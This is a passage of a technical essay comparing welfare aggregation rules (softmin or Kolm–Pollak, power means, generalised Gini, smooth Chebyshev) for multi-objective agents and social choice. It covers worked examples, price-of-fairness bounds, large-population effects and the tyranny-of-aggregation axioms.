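Softmin belongs to a large family of rules that rank profiles by g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ), where g is increasing and concave, so each further point adds less than the one before. For softmin, g(u) = −exp(−βu). All of these rules satisfy anonymity, strong Pareto, separability and the weak form of the Pigou–Dalton principle.

Economists call softmin's ranking the Kolm–Pollak rule. They usually average the penalties instead of adding them:

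K = −(1/β) ln [(1/n) Σ exp(−βuᵢ)].

For a fixed number of objectives, this adds the same constant, (ln n)/β, to every option's value, so the ranking doesn't change. K is easier to interpret because a profile is exactly as good as one that scores K on every objective. C's value is 4 at every β. At β = 1, D's is 5.28, B's is 5.18 and A's is 2.61, so A is worse than an option that scores 3 on every objective.

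Power means are the other common family. For positive scores,

M = (Σuᵖ/n)^(1/p),

which is the ordinary mean at p = 1 and approaches the lowest score as p falls without limit. At p = 0 the formula would divide by zero, and its limit is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores. The economist Anthony Atkinson's rule for comparing income distributions is the power mean with p = 1 − ε, where ε measures aversion to inequality. Rahmattalabi, Jabbari and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Influence Maximization*, use the same ranking in the form of a sum, with g(u) = uᵖ/p, or ln u when p is zero. They note that the ranking approaches leximin's as p falls.

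As p falls, the power means give the same sequence of winners among the four options as softmin. A wins for p from 1 down to about 0.24, D from there to about −7.4, and B below that. The product ranks options as the power mean does at p = 0, so D wins with 14,580, ahead of A with 10,000, B with 5,184 and C with 1,024.

Power means set the exchange rate between objectives by the ratio of their scores, while softmin sets it by the difference. Under a power mean, a point on objective i is worth (uⱼ/uᵢ)^(1−p) points on objective j. With the product, a point on the lower score is worth two on the higher one whether the scores are 1 and 2 or 10 and 20. With softmin at β = 1, it is worth about 2.7 in the first case and 22,000 in the second. Sakamoto (2020), in *Equity Principles and Interpersonal Comparison of Well-being*, accordingly matches Kolm–Pollak to scores whose differences are comparable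 and Atkinson's rule to scores whose ratios are comparable.

Comparing scores by their ratios also makes zero a special case. If one score is zero, the product is zero whatever the other score is, so (0, 1) and (0, 9) tie. Every power mean with a negative p also tends to zero as any one score does. Negative scores cause a worse problem for the product, which ranks (−2, −3) above (2, 2) because 6 is greater than 4. Softmin accepts any real numbers and treats zero like any other score.

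### Weights that depend on rank

Economists call a rank-weighted sum a generalised Gini if its weights never increase from the lowest score to the highest, so that low scores count at least as much as high ones. Equal weights give the ordinary sum, and putting all the weight on the lowest score gives maximin.

The name comes from the Gini index of inequality. Sakamoto points out that the index corresponds to weights that go down in steps of two. With five objectives these are 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, and dividing the weighted sum by 25 gives the mean multiplied by one minus the Gini index. D has a mean of 7.2 and a Gini index of about 0.16, so it scores 6.08. A wins with 6.76. Unlike the index alone, this rule satisfies strong Pareto, because every weight is positive.

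*Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (2022) describes these rules as weighted averages of points on the generalised Lorenz curve, which records the total of the lowest score, the two lowest, the three lowest and so on. For D these running totals are 4, 9, 18, 27 and 36. Their sum is 94, which is also the sum of the scores sorted from lowest to highest and weighted by 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. A generalised Gini therefore combines into one number the totals that Ogryczak and Śliwiński's method maximises one after another to find a leximin optimum.

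In the geometric Gini, each weight is a fixed fraction α of the one before, so the weights are 1, α, α² and so on. The rule is the plain sum at α = 1, and Endriss notes that its ranking converges to leximin's as α goes to zero. On the four options, A wins when α is above about 0.51, D wins between 0.25 and 0.51, and B wins below 0.25. At α = 0.5, D beats A by 10.44 to 10.38. Sakamoto (2025) reports in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* that Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden proposed the geometric Gini as a compromise between adding up everyone's gains and protecting one badly-off person from many small claims.

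Rank-weighted sums are continuous but not smooth. While the order of the scores stays the same, the sum behaves like an ordinary weighted sum, with a constant exchange rate. When two scores change places, the rate jumps. Because the weights depend only on rank, the lowest score gets the same weight whether it is very low or only slightly low.

A planner can combine rank weights with a curve. A theorem that d'Aspremont and Gevers assemble from Udo Ebert's work includes a version of softmin that multiplies each penalty by a rank weight before adding, and similar versions of the power means and the product. The theorem assumes continuity. Sakamoto (2024) drops that assumption in *Old and new joint characterizations of leximin and variants of rank-weighted utilitarianism* and derives a wider class called generalised leximin. These rules divide the sorted positions into consecutive blocks, compare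 the weighted sums of the lowest block, and go on to the next block only if those tie. If the first block is the lowest score and the second is the other four positions, equally weighted, B, C and D tie at 4 and D then wins with 32 points to B's 24. If the first block holds the two lowest scores, A wins because its 1 + 10 is more than B's 4 + 6, so a generalised leximin rule may not protect the lowest score.

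### How far one score can fall

Suppose two objectives both score 10, and the second can rise without limit. How far can the first fall before no gain in the second can make up for it?

| Rule | How far the first score can fall |
|---|---|
| Plain sum | Without limit |
| Rank-weighted sum, weights 2 and 1 | Without limit |
| Sum of square roots (p = 1/2) | To 0, if the second reaches 40 |
| Product (p = 0) | To any level above 0 |
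| Power mean with p = −1 | To any level above 5 |
| Softmin with β = 0.1 | To any level above 3.07 |
| Softmin with β = 1 | To any level above 9.31 |
| Maximin or leximin | Not below 10 |

Softmin limits how far one score can fall in exchange for a gain in another, because a penalty can never be less than zero. If both objectives score 10, each has a penalty of exp(−10β). Raising the second score can at most remove its penalty, so the first objective's penalty can at most double before the total gets worse. It doubles when the first score falls by (ln 2)/β, which is 0.69 points at β = 1 and 6.9 points at β = 0.1. Power means with negative p limit the fall for the same reason. When p is positive, uᵖ grows without limit as the second score rises, so a large enough gain can offset a fall in the first score to zero.

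The rank-weighted sum ranks (−10, 51) above (10, 10), by 31 to 30, even though it doubles the weight of the lower score. Many rules make low scores count for more, but limiting how much gains elsewhere can make up for a low score requires a curve that levels off.

### Smooth Chebyshev scalarisation

The Chebyshev rule judges a profile by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point z. Its smooth version ranks profiles by

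−μ ln Σ exp(wᵢ(zᵢ − uᵢ)/μ).

This is softmin applied to the rescaled scores wᵢ(uᵢ − zᵢ), with sharpness 1/μ. With every weight set to 1 and the ideal point at (10, 10, 10, 10, 9), it picks A at μ = 10, D at μ = 2 and B at μ = 1. The Chebyshev rule also picks B.

Softmin has a practical advantage over a hard minimum for programs that learn by small steps. At each step, such a program calculates how slight changes to its settings would affect each score, then moves in the direction that most improves the combined value. Under a hard minimum, only the lowest score affects that direction. With scores of 3 and 3.1, the program works only on the first objective. If this lowers the second score below the first, the direction changes abruptly, and the program may go back and forth between the two. Softmin at β = 1 gives the objectives weights of about 0.52 and 0.48, which change gradually as the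 scores do.

Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, describe a further problem for neural networks, which use the same internal features for several objectives. An objective that isn't currently the lowest gets almost no training signal, so the network can lose features that this objective will need later. They trained a wheeled robot to find scattered objects while exploring an area and limiting its own exposure. For eight sets of preference weights, they compared fixed values of μ using hypervolume, where higher is better:

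| Rule | Hypervolume |
|---|---|
| Hard Chebyshev | 0.122 |
| Smooth, μ = 0.01 | 0.125 |
| Smooth, μ = 0.1 | 0.140 |
| Smooth, μ = 1 | 0.187 |
| Smooth, μ = 10 | 0.200 |
| Weighted sum | 0.199 |

As the theory predicts, the sharpest setting performs like the hard rule and the softest like the weighted sum. Results improve steadily as the rule gets softer, so in this task any benefit from reaching dents in the front was smaller than the harm that sharpness did to training. However, the standard deviations are between 0.05 and 0.08, so the differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

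Murillo-González and colleagues' own method, which makes the rule sharper as training goes on and softens it again whenever the objectives' gradients conflict, reached 0.291. Their other comparisons suggest that the changing sharpness contributed less to this result than they claim. With μ fixed at 5 and the rest of the method unchanged, the robot reached 0.290, and even μ = 0.01 gave 0.276. The result fell to 0.187 when they kept the changing sharpness but left out a step that removes the conflicting part of each gradient. They defend varying μ on the grounds that the best fixed value did very badly for some preference weights.

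Murillo-González and colleagues give the gradient as exp(wᵢ(zᵢ − uᵢ)/μ) divided by the sum of such terms, but the correct derivative also has a factor of wᵢ. This omission matters when implementing the method with unequal preference weights.

Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, use smooth Chebyshev to train one neural network that takes the preference weights as an input, so that a user can change the weights without retraining it. This is hard with a weighted sum because a small change in the weights can move the best profile to a distant corner of the front. They prove that when the attainable average scores form a convex polytope, smooth Chebyshev has exactly one best profile for each set of positive weights, and that this profile is on the Pareto front. The best profile also moves continuously as the weights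 change, and every profile on the front is best for some weights.

In the earlier example, an agent mixes actions with rewards of (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). With equal weights, all mixtures have the same weighted sum, but with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, (0.8, 0.2) alone is best. Under smooth Chebyshev with an ideal point of (1, 1) and μ = 0.1, the same change in weights moves the best mixture from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.57, 0.43). A network can learn a gradual change like this much more easily than a jump.

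### Choosing the sharpness

The main objection to softmin is that someone has to choose β, and no axiom determines its value. Anonymity, strong Pareto, separability, continuity and a preference for equal transfers all hold at every positive β. Adding a requirement about units or zero points can single out the exponential family or the power family, but d'Aspremont and Gevers's theorem still leaves the parameter's value open. The plain sum and leximin have no parameter to choose. A critic can fairly say that softmin doesn't settle the original disagreement about how much priority low scores deserve.

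That is true, but a planner who picks the sum or leximin has also answered the question, by choosing one end of the range. An extreme setting isn't less arbitrary just because it needs no number. A parameter at least lets people state how much they disagree, and their disagreement may not affect the choice.

One way to set β is to ask the planner about a simple trade. Suppose two objectives score 4 and 6, and the planner would give up at most 0.03 points on the higher one to gain 0.01 on the lower. The exchange rate is then 3, so exp(2β) = 3 and β is about 0.55. Softmin then picks D, as it would for any rate between about 1.4 and 15.6, so the planner's answer needn't be precise.

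We can test whether softmin has the right shape by asking the planner a further question, this time at scores of 4 and 8. There, a sharpness of 0.55 implies a rate of 9, while the power mean that fits the first answer implies about 6.5. If the planner's answer is far from 9, no single β describes what the planner wants. Answers may also depend on how we phrase the question. People will probably protect the low score more if we ask how far one score may fall in return for an unlimited gain on another than if we ask about small trades.

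Rahmattalabi and colleagues suggest looking at solutions instead. They used power means to choose which residents of Sitka, Alaska, would pass landslide advice to people they knew. Each community's score was the share of its members whom the advice would reach. The researchers simulated the social network of 5,940 people in 16 communities, using interviews and voter lists. Depending on the power, the gap between the best-reached and worst-reached communities ranged from 26% down to 4%, and the loss in the total number of people reached ranged from 5% up to 36%. Maximin's loss went above 40%. The researchers recommend trying a moderate number of powers and taking the highest one whose gap the user can accept.

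I find this more practical than asking for β directly, because people can judge a gap between communities more easily than an exponent. But they are then deciding how large a gap is tolerable rather than how much priority low scores deserve. The gap is a poor guide by itself, because lowering the best-reached community's score would also close it.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues, in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, reduce the number of solutions to inspect by finding a portfolio, a small set of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every power p up to 1. Their algorithm uses the fact that a profile's power mean never falls as p rises. It starts with the policy that is best for the minimum. That policy remains good enough as p rises until the best attainable power mean is too far above what the policy achieves, and the algorithm then adds the policy that is best at that point.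 The number of policies grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest attainable rewards.

In one of their test problems, a portfolio of three policies reached at least 97% of the best attainable power mean at every p. Three random policies guaranteed only 54%, and policies optimised for three random values of p guaranteed 65%. Finding the first portfolio took 44 rounds of optimisation, while a quicker method took three rounds to find one that guaranteed 92%. A larger portfolio was not always better, as one with eight policies guaranteed 87%.

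An even smaller portfolio is enough for the four-option table. D alone reaches at least 87% of the best power mean at every p up to 1, and A and D together reach more than 99%. This pair leaves out B, which leximin prefers to D because B's second-lowest score is higher. Where B has the highest power mean, it exceeds D's by less than half a percent. But a planner who cares about the difference between 5 and 6 on the second-lowest score would want to see B as well, so the leximin optimum is worth adding to any portfolio chosen this way.

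## What happens as the number of objectives grows

The examples so far had a handful of objectives, but a company may track fifty performance measures, and a tax law affects millions of people. Some researchers who train learning agents object that maximin and leximin become inflexible with so many objectives, because almost anything an agent does makes some objective worse. Whether they are right depends on what the planner can do about the lowest score.

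### The lowest of many scores

Suppose every score comes independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 10. All n scores of an option exceed t with probability (1 − t/10)ⁿ, so its lowest score averages 10/(n + 1), which is 1.67 with five objectives and 0.196 with fifty. About one option in 32 scores at least 5 on all of five objectives, but only about one in 10¹⁵ does so on all of fifty. If the planner has a hundred options, the best of their lowest scores is typically about 6.3 with five objectives and 0.95 with fifty.

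Maximin only compares options with each other, so low minimums are not a problem in themselves. But with fifty objectives, the comparison depends on only one of each option's fifty scores. Under the same assumptions, the correlation between an option's lowest score and its average is √(3/(n + 2)) for n objectives, which is 0.65 with five objectives, 0.24 with fifty and 0.08 with 500. A planner who chooses by the lowest of 500 scores therefore learns almost nothing about the other 499.

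When scores can take any value, they almost never tie, so leximin almost always chooses the same option as maximin. Leximin helps when scores are whole numbers. If each score is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10, more than 99% of options with fifty objectives have at least one zero. Maximin ranks all of these equally, while leximin prefers the one with the fewest zeros. Higher scores matter to leximin only when two options have the same number of zeros.

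The objection that maximin and leximin are inflexible is strongest when all of an agent's objectives have equal scores. Suppose every objective scores 5, and each action has an independent 2% chance of lowering each score. Both rules reject an action that lowers even one score, however much it raises the others. The share of actions that lower no score is 90% with five objectives, 36% with fifty, and about one in 24,000 with 500. The rules allow more when scores are uneven. If one objective scores 2 and the rest score 5, both rules accept any action that raises the 2, even if it lowers all the others to 3.

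These calculations depend heavily on the scores being independent. If the scores rise and fall together, the lowest stays close to the average however many there are. Fifty measures that consist of ten versions of each of five goals behave like five objectives, which is another reason to shorten the list before choosing a rule.

### The price of fairness

A planner who can design options, instead of picking from a random list, can move resources towards whichever objective scores lowest. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, asked how much this can cost. They define the price of fairness as the share of the best attainable total that a planner gives up:

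(highest total − total under the fair rule) / highest total.

The motivating case is air traffic. Researchers had worked out schedules that would greatly reduce the total cost of delays, but the industry had not adopted most of them, apparently because they would have left some airlines worse off.

What Bertsimas and colleagues call max-min fairness is leximin. They assume that scores are never negative, that any mixture of two attainable profiles is attainable, and that everyone has the same highest attainable score. With n people, the price of leximin is then at most

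1 − 4n/(n + 1)².

They also study proportional fairness, which maximises the product of the scores, and show that its price of fairness with n people is at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n. For every n, some set of options reaches the leximin bound, but they could prove the same of the product bound only when n is a perfect square. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023) gives the exact worst case for the product at every n. With two people it is 6.7%, compared with the earlier bound of 8.6%.

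| People | Worst loss under leximin | Worst loss under the product |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 44.4% | 30.0% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 46.7% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 73.7% |
| 100 | 96.1% | 81.0% |

To check the leximin bound, we rescale the scores so that each person's highest is 1, and let φ be the highest score that everyone can reach at once. Leximin gives everyone at least φ, so its total over n people is at least nφ.

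The total for any attainable profile is at most n + 1 − 1/φ. Because the attainable set is convex, there are non-negative weights, adding up to 1, under which no attainable profile has a weighted sum above φ. Each person can reach 1 on their own, so no weight exceeds φ. In any attainable profile, the weighted shortfall from a perfect score is at least 1 − φ, so the unweighted shortfall is at least (1 − φ)/φ. Subtracting this from the perfect total of n gives the bound.

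The ratio of the two totals is smallest at φ = 2/(n + 1), where it equals 4n/(n + 1)². With 100 people, everyone gets about 0.02 and the total is just under 2, although a total of 50.5 was possible.

### A network that attains the bound

Bertsimas and colleagues describe a communication network that loses exactly this much. The network is a line of k links, each able to carry one unit of traffic. It has k short connections, which use one link each, and k − 1 long connections, which run the whole length of the line. Each connection's score is the traffic it gets.

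To maximise the total, the planner gives every short connection a full unit and the long ones nothing, for a total of k, the number of links. Leximin gives every connection 1/k, because each link carries one short connection and all k − 1 long ones. With three links and five connections, the total falls from 3 to 5/3, a loss of 44%. With fifty links and 99 connections, it falls from 50 to 1.98, a loss of 96%.

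The loss is so large because a unit of traffic on a long connection uses up capacity that could have carried a unit on each of the k short ones. Leximin makes no allowance for this. Maximising the product loses less, because it gives a short connection k times as much as a long one. With fifty links, the short connections get about 0.505 each and the long ones about 0.01, for a total of 25.75 and a loss of 48.5%.

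Having many objectives does not by itself produce a loss. If a thousand people share a fixed sum of money and their scores are the amounts they receive, every division that uses up the money has the same total, so leximin does not reduce the total. When mixtures are unavailable, the loss can be large even with two people. Bertsimas and colleagues give a case where one person can take everything and score 1, or the two can split the resources and score ε each. As ε approaches zero, the loss from splitting approaches 100%.

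### When some people can gain more than others

The bound also depends on everyone having the same highest attainable score. When these maximums differ, Bertsimas and colleagues divide each person's score by that person's maximum before applying leximin. Cao and colleagues prove that, for both leximin and the product, the loss can then come as close as we like to 1 − 1/n, which is 50% with two people and 90% with ten.

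The worst case occurs when one person can gain far more than all the others combined. If everyone competes for one divisible resource, an equal division gives each person 1/n of their own maximum. The total is then little more than 1/n of what that one person could have gained from the whole resource.

Without the rescaling, there is no such limit. Suppose all of a resource is worth 100 points to one person and 1 point to another. Equal fractions give (50, 0.5), a loss of about half the best possible total. Equal scores give (0.99, 0.99), a loss of 98%, and this loss grows with the first person's maximum score. A planner can't always avoid this by rescaling. Cao and colleagues mention kidney transplants, where the scores are quality-adjusted years of life. Dividing each patient's years by the most that patient could gain would treat a month for one patient as equal to a decade for another.

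All these figures measure loss by the fall in the total, and supporters of leximin don't accept that the total is what matters. But the network should trouble even them, because fifty connections lose almost everything so that 49 others can have a fiftieth of a unit each.

### Random markets, where the loss vanishes

A result from September 2026 suggests the opposite. In *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities*, Glazner and Leshem (2026) consider a planner who hands out indivisible goods. Each person's value for each good is drawn independently from the same distribution. Glazner and Leshem ask how much of the highest possible total value the planner loses by maximising the total value received by the worst-off person.

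In the simplest case there are n people and n goods, so everyone must get exactly one good to avoid a score of zero. A person and a good are linked if the person values the good at τ or more. Everyone can get at least τ exactly when each person can be paired with a different good they are linked to. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed in the 1960s that, when n is large, such a pairing almost certainly exists once the chance of each link is slightly above (ln n)/n. With 100 people that is about 5%, so everyone can have a good from roughly the top 5% of the range of values.

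If values are uniform between 0 and 10, the lowest score is about 9.5, compared with an average of 0.1 in a random allocation. The highest possible total is about 990, so the planner loses at most around 5%, compared with 96% in the worst case for 100 people. The loss tends to zero as the market grows. Glazner and Leshem prove the same for any fixed number of goods per person, and for a fixed number of people as the number of goods grows.

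In the last case, giving every good to whoever values it most maximises the total. Since nobody's values are higher than anyone else's on average, each person receives about the same number of goods. With enough goods, their totals are nearly equal, so maximin can raise the lowest total only slightly.

Unlike the network example, this result assumes that everyone's values come from the same distribution, so nobody is consistently harder to help, as the long connections are in the network. Suppose instead that 1,000 goods are each worth 1 to one person and 0.01 to another. Maximin gives the second person 990 of them, for scores of 10 and 9.9, and loses 98% of the possible total. Adding more goods would not reduce that percentage.

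When the number of people grows too, the proof also needs light tails, meaning that extremely high values are rare enough. The highest total depends on the best of n values for each good, while the lowest score only has to reach about the top (ln n)/n of the distribution. For light-tailed distributions, the ratio of these two levels approaches 1 as n grows, though sometimes very slowly. With exponentially distributed values and 100 people, the lowest score is about 3.1 and the highest total averages 5.2 per person, so the proof guarantees only that the loss is below roughly 40%. With a million people, the guaranteed limit is still about 22%. With heavier tails, where a few matches are worth far more than the rest, the ratio can stay away from 1, and Glazner and Leshem leave that case open.

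For an agent with many goals, the number of goals is a poor guide to how much it will lose by using maximin. It loses little if it makes many separate choices, adds up the results for each goal, and can advance all the goals about equally easily, but it can lose nearly everything if one goal is hard to advance.

### Softmin at five objectives and at five hundred

Softmin falls furthest below the minimum when all n scores are equal, and the gap is then (ln n)/β. At β = 1, this is 1.6 points with five objectives and 6.2 with 500. The Kolm–Pollak form removes this gap by averaging the penalties instead of summing them.

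Under the Kolm–Pollak value, a single low score matters less as the number of objectives grows, because its penalty stays the same but is averaged with more others. For example, at β = 1, a profile that scores 1 on one objective and 10 on all the others is as good as a profile of 2.6 throughout if there are five objectives, and as good as one of 7.2 throughout if there are 500.

At β = 0.5, softmin weights a point on the score of 1 about 90 times as heavily as a point on any one of the 10s, regardless of how many 10s there are. With five objectives, the lowest score has 96% of the total weight. With 500, it has only 15%, because the small weights on the other 499 add up. Whether many small gains should be able to outweigh one large loss is a moral question.

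A planner who wants the Kolm–Pollak value to stay within half a point of the minimum needs a sharpness of 2 ln n, which is 3.2 for five objectives and 12.4 for 500. Raising the sharpness this much also changes the exchange rate between two scores one point apart. With five objectives, a small gain in the lower score is worth 25 times the same gain in the higher one, and with 500 it is worth 250,000 times as much. As the number of objectives grows, the planner can hold either the closeness to the minimum or the exchange rate constant, but not both.

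Keeping β fixed avoids the problem that maximin had with random scores. With uniform scores from 0 to 10 and β = 1, the Kolm–Pollak value of a typical option settles at about 2.3 as objectives are added, while the minimum falls towards zero. The correlation between an option's average and its total penalty is about −0.69 for any number of objectives. A planner using softmin therefore still takes account of all the scores, but moves further from maximin as the list grows.

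### Objectives that a choice leaves alone

An agent with 500 objectives will usually face choices that affect only a few of them. The scores on the other objectives don't affect how the options rank under the sum, leximin and softmin, which are separable. They can change the ranking under maximin and rank-weighted sums, and for rank-weighted sums the effect depends on the weights.

In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) work out what happens as a population grows. They compare two groups of people in the presence of a background population, whose members exist with the same welfare whichever option the planner picks. They then increase the size of the background population while keeping its distribution of welfare fixed.

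Suppose a rule gives the lowest score a weight of 2 and every other score a weight of 1. It ranks (4, 6) above (2, 9), by 14 to 13. If we add an unaffected person with a score of 1, that person takes the weight of 2, and (2, 9) wins by 13 to 12. The plain sum also favours (2, 9). Tarsney and Thomas prove a general version of this result for rules whose weights fall towards a level above zero. With enough unaffected people, such a rule ranks changes as the plain sum does, provided that nobody affected is worse off than the worst-off unaffected person. The unaffected people fill the positions where the weights are still falling, so everyone else has nearly the same weight.

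Other egalitarian rules come to resemble a sum of curved scores. One such rule takes the total score and subtracts a quarter of the average gap between two people's scores, multiplied by the number of people. Against a large background of people the choice doesn't affect, a point counts for 1.5 if it goes to someone below everyone else, 1 if it goes to someone in the middle, and 0.5 if it goes to someone above everyone else. How much a point counts depends on where the person who gets it stands relative to the background, and hardly at all on the other people the choice affects.

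The geometric Gini, by contrast, can move towards leximin as objectives are added, because its weights fall towards zero. Suppose each weight is half the one before, starting from the lowest score. One option gives two people 99 each, and another gives them 98 and 1,000. If they are the only people, the second option wins easily. But if ten unaffected people score 100, the person with 1,000 moves to twelfth place, where the weight is 1/2,048 of the first. The first option now wins, so one point for the lower person outweighs 901 points for the other. Tarsney and Thomas prove that with a varied enough background, this rule ranks changes among a fixed number of people as leximin does. A planner who chose the geometric Gini as a compromise between leximin and the sum would therefore get rankings closer to leximin's as the list of objectives grew.

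The size of the background needed for a reversal depends on the options and on how quickly the weights shrink. If the 1,000 in the example were 10,000, the reversal would take fourteen unaffected people instead of ten. If the 1,000 stayed the same but each weight were nine-tenths of the one before, it would take 86. Such numbers are easy to reach when the objectives are people or animals. Tarsney and Thomas estimate conservatively that about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs, and no present choice affects how well their lives went.

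One reply is to leave unaffected objectives out of the calculation. Tarsney and Thomas object to a version that counts only the people the agent's choice could still affect, because two agents with the same rule and the same information can then count different people and work against each other. In the example with the double weight, an official who counts only the two people affected picks (4, 6), while a colleague who also counts the person with a score of 1 picks (2, 9).

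## Many small gains against one large loss

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a man named Jones trapped under fallen equipment in a television station's transmitter room. The equipment has crushed his hand and keeps giving him very painful electric shocks. Freeing him would take the station off the air for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury won't get worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, whether one million people are watching or a hundred million.

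The plain sum gives a different answer once the audience is large enough. Suppose Jones scores 1 if he waits and 6 if we rescue him, and the interruption lowers each viewer from 10 to 9.9. Maximizing the sum then means leaving him there if more than 50 people are watching. Hart points out that adding up harms has this kind of consequence even when each harm is only a fleeting itch.

Maximin and leximin require rescuing Jones, but they give a bad result in the reverse case. Suppose Jones is free but has the lowest score. A planner can raise his score by a thousandth of a point, but only by lowering a million other people from 9 to 7. Both rules require the planner to do it. Economists call the sum's mistake the tyranny of aggregation and maximin's mistake the tyranny of non-aggregation.

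### How people answer

Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny puzzle in welfare economics*, presented two scenarios to respondents, including some at the London School of Economics and the Norwegian School of Economics. In one, people with £50,000 a year each lose £1 so that a person with £10,000 can gain. In the other, a poorer person loses £1 so that richer people can gain £100 each. About half of the respondents saw the scenarios in reverse order.

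A majority rejected both tyrannies. They would take £1 from each of the rich for a large enough gain to the poor person, and £1 from the poor person if enough rich people gained. But they disagreed about what counts as enough. When the researchers asked how many people had to gain £100, 23% of the answers were "one". About 45% were below a tenth of the median answer, and 36% were more than ten times the median.

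Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) asked a representative sample of 389 British people to choose between curing 100 people of a fatal disorder and curing 100 people of something less serious, either paraplegia or a mildly uncomfortable nail disease. Those who put the fatal disorder first then said how many cures of the other condition would be equally worthwhile, or that no number would be enough. 44% did not always put the fatal disorder first, even though the groups were the same size. Of the rest, one-fifth thought enough cases of either lesser condition could outweigh the deaths, and more than half gave answers that fit limited aggregation, on which many cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death but no number of cases of nail disease can.

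Earlier surveys found a similar pattern. In one that Luptakova and Voorhoeve review, 42 students compared saving ten people from fatal appendicitis with curing a larger group of a less serious condition. About 40% thought saving the ten was better than curing any number of people of nearly harmless cysts, but only 5% thought so when the condition was a benign tumour that causes debilitating headaches.

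Such answers depend partly on how the question is asked. In American surveys, when people were asked which of two equal-sized groups with conditions of different severity benefited more, 43% rated the groups equal. This fell to 12% when researchers reminded people that the group they didn't choose would go untreated. The surveys are therefore better evidence that people dislike both extremes than evidence for any particular boundary between them.

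### Fleurbaey and Tungodden's axioms

In *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010), the economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden asked whether any rule could avoid both tyrannies. Their axioms concern a change from profile u to profile v, where each score in a profile is one person's welfare. We write v ≽ u for "v is at least as good as u", v ≻ u for "v is better than u", and k∗u for k copies of u. The ranking must be transitive.

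- **Minimal aggregation.** For some population size, one person may lose a little if everyone else gains enough. For every profile u of that size, there are amounts γ > δ > 0 such that v ≽ u whenever vᵢ ≥ uᵢ − δ for one person i and vⱼ ≥ uⱼ + γ for everyone else.
- **Minimal non-aggregation.** A large enough gain to a very badly-off person justifies a small enough loss to any number of the best-off. There are levels q < r and amounts α > β > 0 such that v ≽ u whenever one of the worst-off gains at least α and stays at or below q, some or all of the best-off lose at most β each but remain the best-off and at or above r, and nobody else's score changes.
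- **Replication invariance.** Copying everyone the same number of times leaves the ranking unchanged, so v ≽ u exactly when k∗v ≽ k∗u.
- **Weak Pareto.** If vᵢ > uᵢ for every person i, then v ≻ u.
- **Pigou–Dalton transfer.** Moving points from a higher score to a lower one doesn't make the profile worse, provided the two don't change places. If vᵢ = uᵢ − ε ≥ vⱼ = uⱼ + ε for some ε > 0 and nobody else's score changes, then v ≽ u.

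(Here β is the size of a loss, not softmin's sharpness.) No rule satisfies all five. The first two do not contradict each other directly, and the conflict appears only when a planner applies non-aggregation many times in a row.

### A chain of a hundred steps

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, illustrate the conflict with 100 people at 0 and 400 at 200. Suppose that if someone is below 10 and the best-off are above 80, a gain of at least 2 for that person justifies a loss of 1 for each of the best-off. At each step, one person rises from 0 to 3 and each of the 400 loses 1.

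| After step | People at the bottom | Score of the 400 at the top |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 at 0 | 200 |
| 1 | 1 at 3, 99 at 0 | 199 |
| 2 | 2 at 3, 98 at 0 | 198 |
| 99 | 99 at 3, 1 at 0 | 101 |
| 100 | 100 at 3 | 100 |

Non-aggregation implies that each step leads to a profile at least as good as the one before, so the last profile is at least as good as the first. The first consists of 100 copies of (0, 200, 200, 200, 200), and the last consists of 100 copies of (3, 100, 100, 100, 100). By replication invariance, (3, 100, 100, 100, 100) is therefore at least as good as (0, 200, 200, 200, 200). Someone who thinks that four gains of 100 outweigh a loss of 3 has to reject this conclusion.

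A defender of the worst-off might accept a trade in which one person at the bottom gains 3 points and everyone at the top loses 1, since 3 points could matter a lot to somebody at 0. Pigou–Dalton transfer makes the trade harder to accept by dividing the gain among many people. Take 30,000 copies of (0, 200, 200, 200, 200). In each round, the trade is made once, and transfers then spread the 3 points equally over all 30,000 people at the bottom. After 100 rounds, each of them has gained 300/30,000 = 0.01, while everyone at the top has lost 100. By replication invariance, (0.01, 100, 100, 100, 100) is at least as good as (0, 200, 200, 200, 200). Weak Pareto then makes (0.02, 101, 101, 101, 101) strictly better than both.

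We can make the gain as small as we like by adding copies, and the loss as large as we like by adding rounds and raising the starting point. This contradicts minimal aggregation for five people, and the same construction works for other population sizes.

With fixed levels q and r, the argument covers only profiles where the worst-off are very low and the others are high. If the worst-off have the same protection at every level, the argument leads to maximin. The proof that B beats A in the four-option table starts with 3,000 copies of (2, 11, 11, 11, 11), which is better than A for everyone once we sort the scores. Suppose a gain of 0.4 for one of the worst-off justifies a loss of 0.001 for each of the best-off. After 7,500 rounds of gains and transfers, the low scores rise from 2 to 3 and the high ones fall from 11 to 3.5. Since B is better than (3, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5) for everyone, B beats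 A.

A similar chain connects any two profiles with different minimums, so the one with the higher minimum always ranks higher. The axioms leave open only how to break ties. Hammond equity leads to maximin by assuming that a tiny gain for a worse-off person can justify a huge loss for a better-off one. In this chain, every loss is tiny compared with the gain that justifies it, and the huge loss appears only at the end.

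### Where softmin falls

Softmin satisfies every axiom on the list except minimal non-aggregation. With only two scores, it limits how far one can fall in return for a gain in the other. But each additional person adds a penalty, and the sum of these penalties can grow without limit, so small gains for enough people can outweigh a large loss for one.

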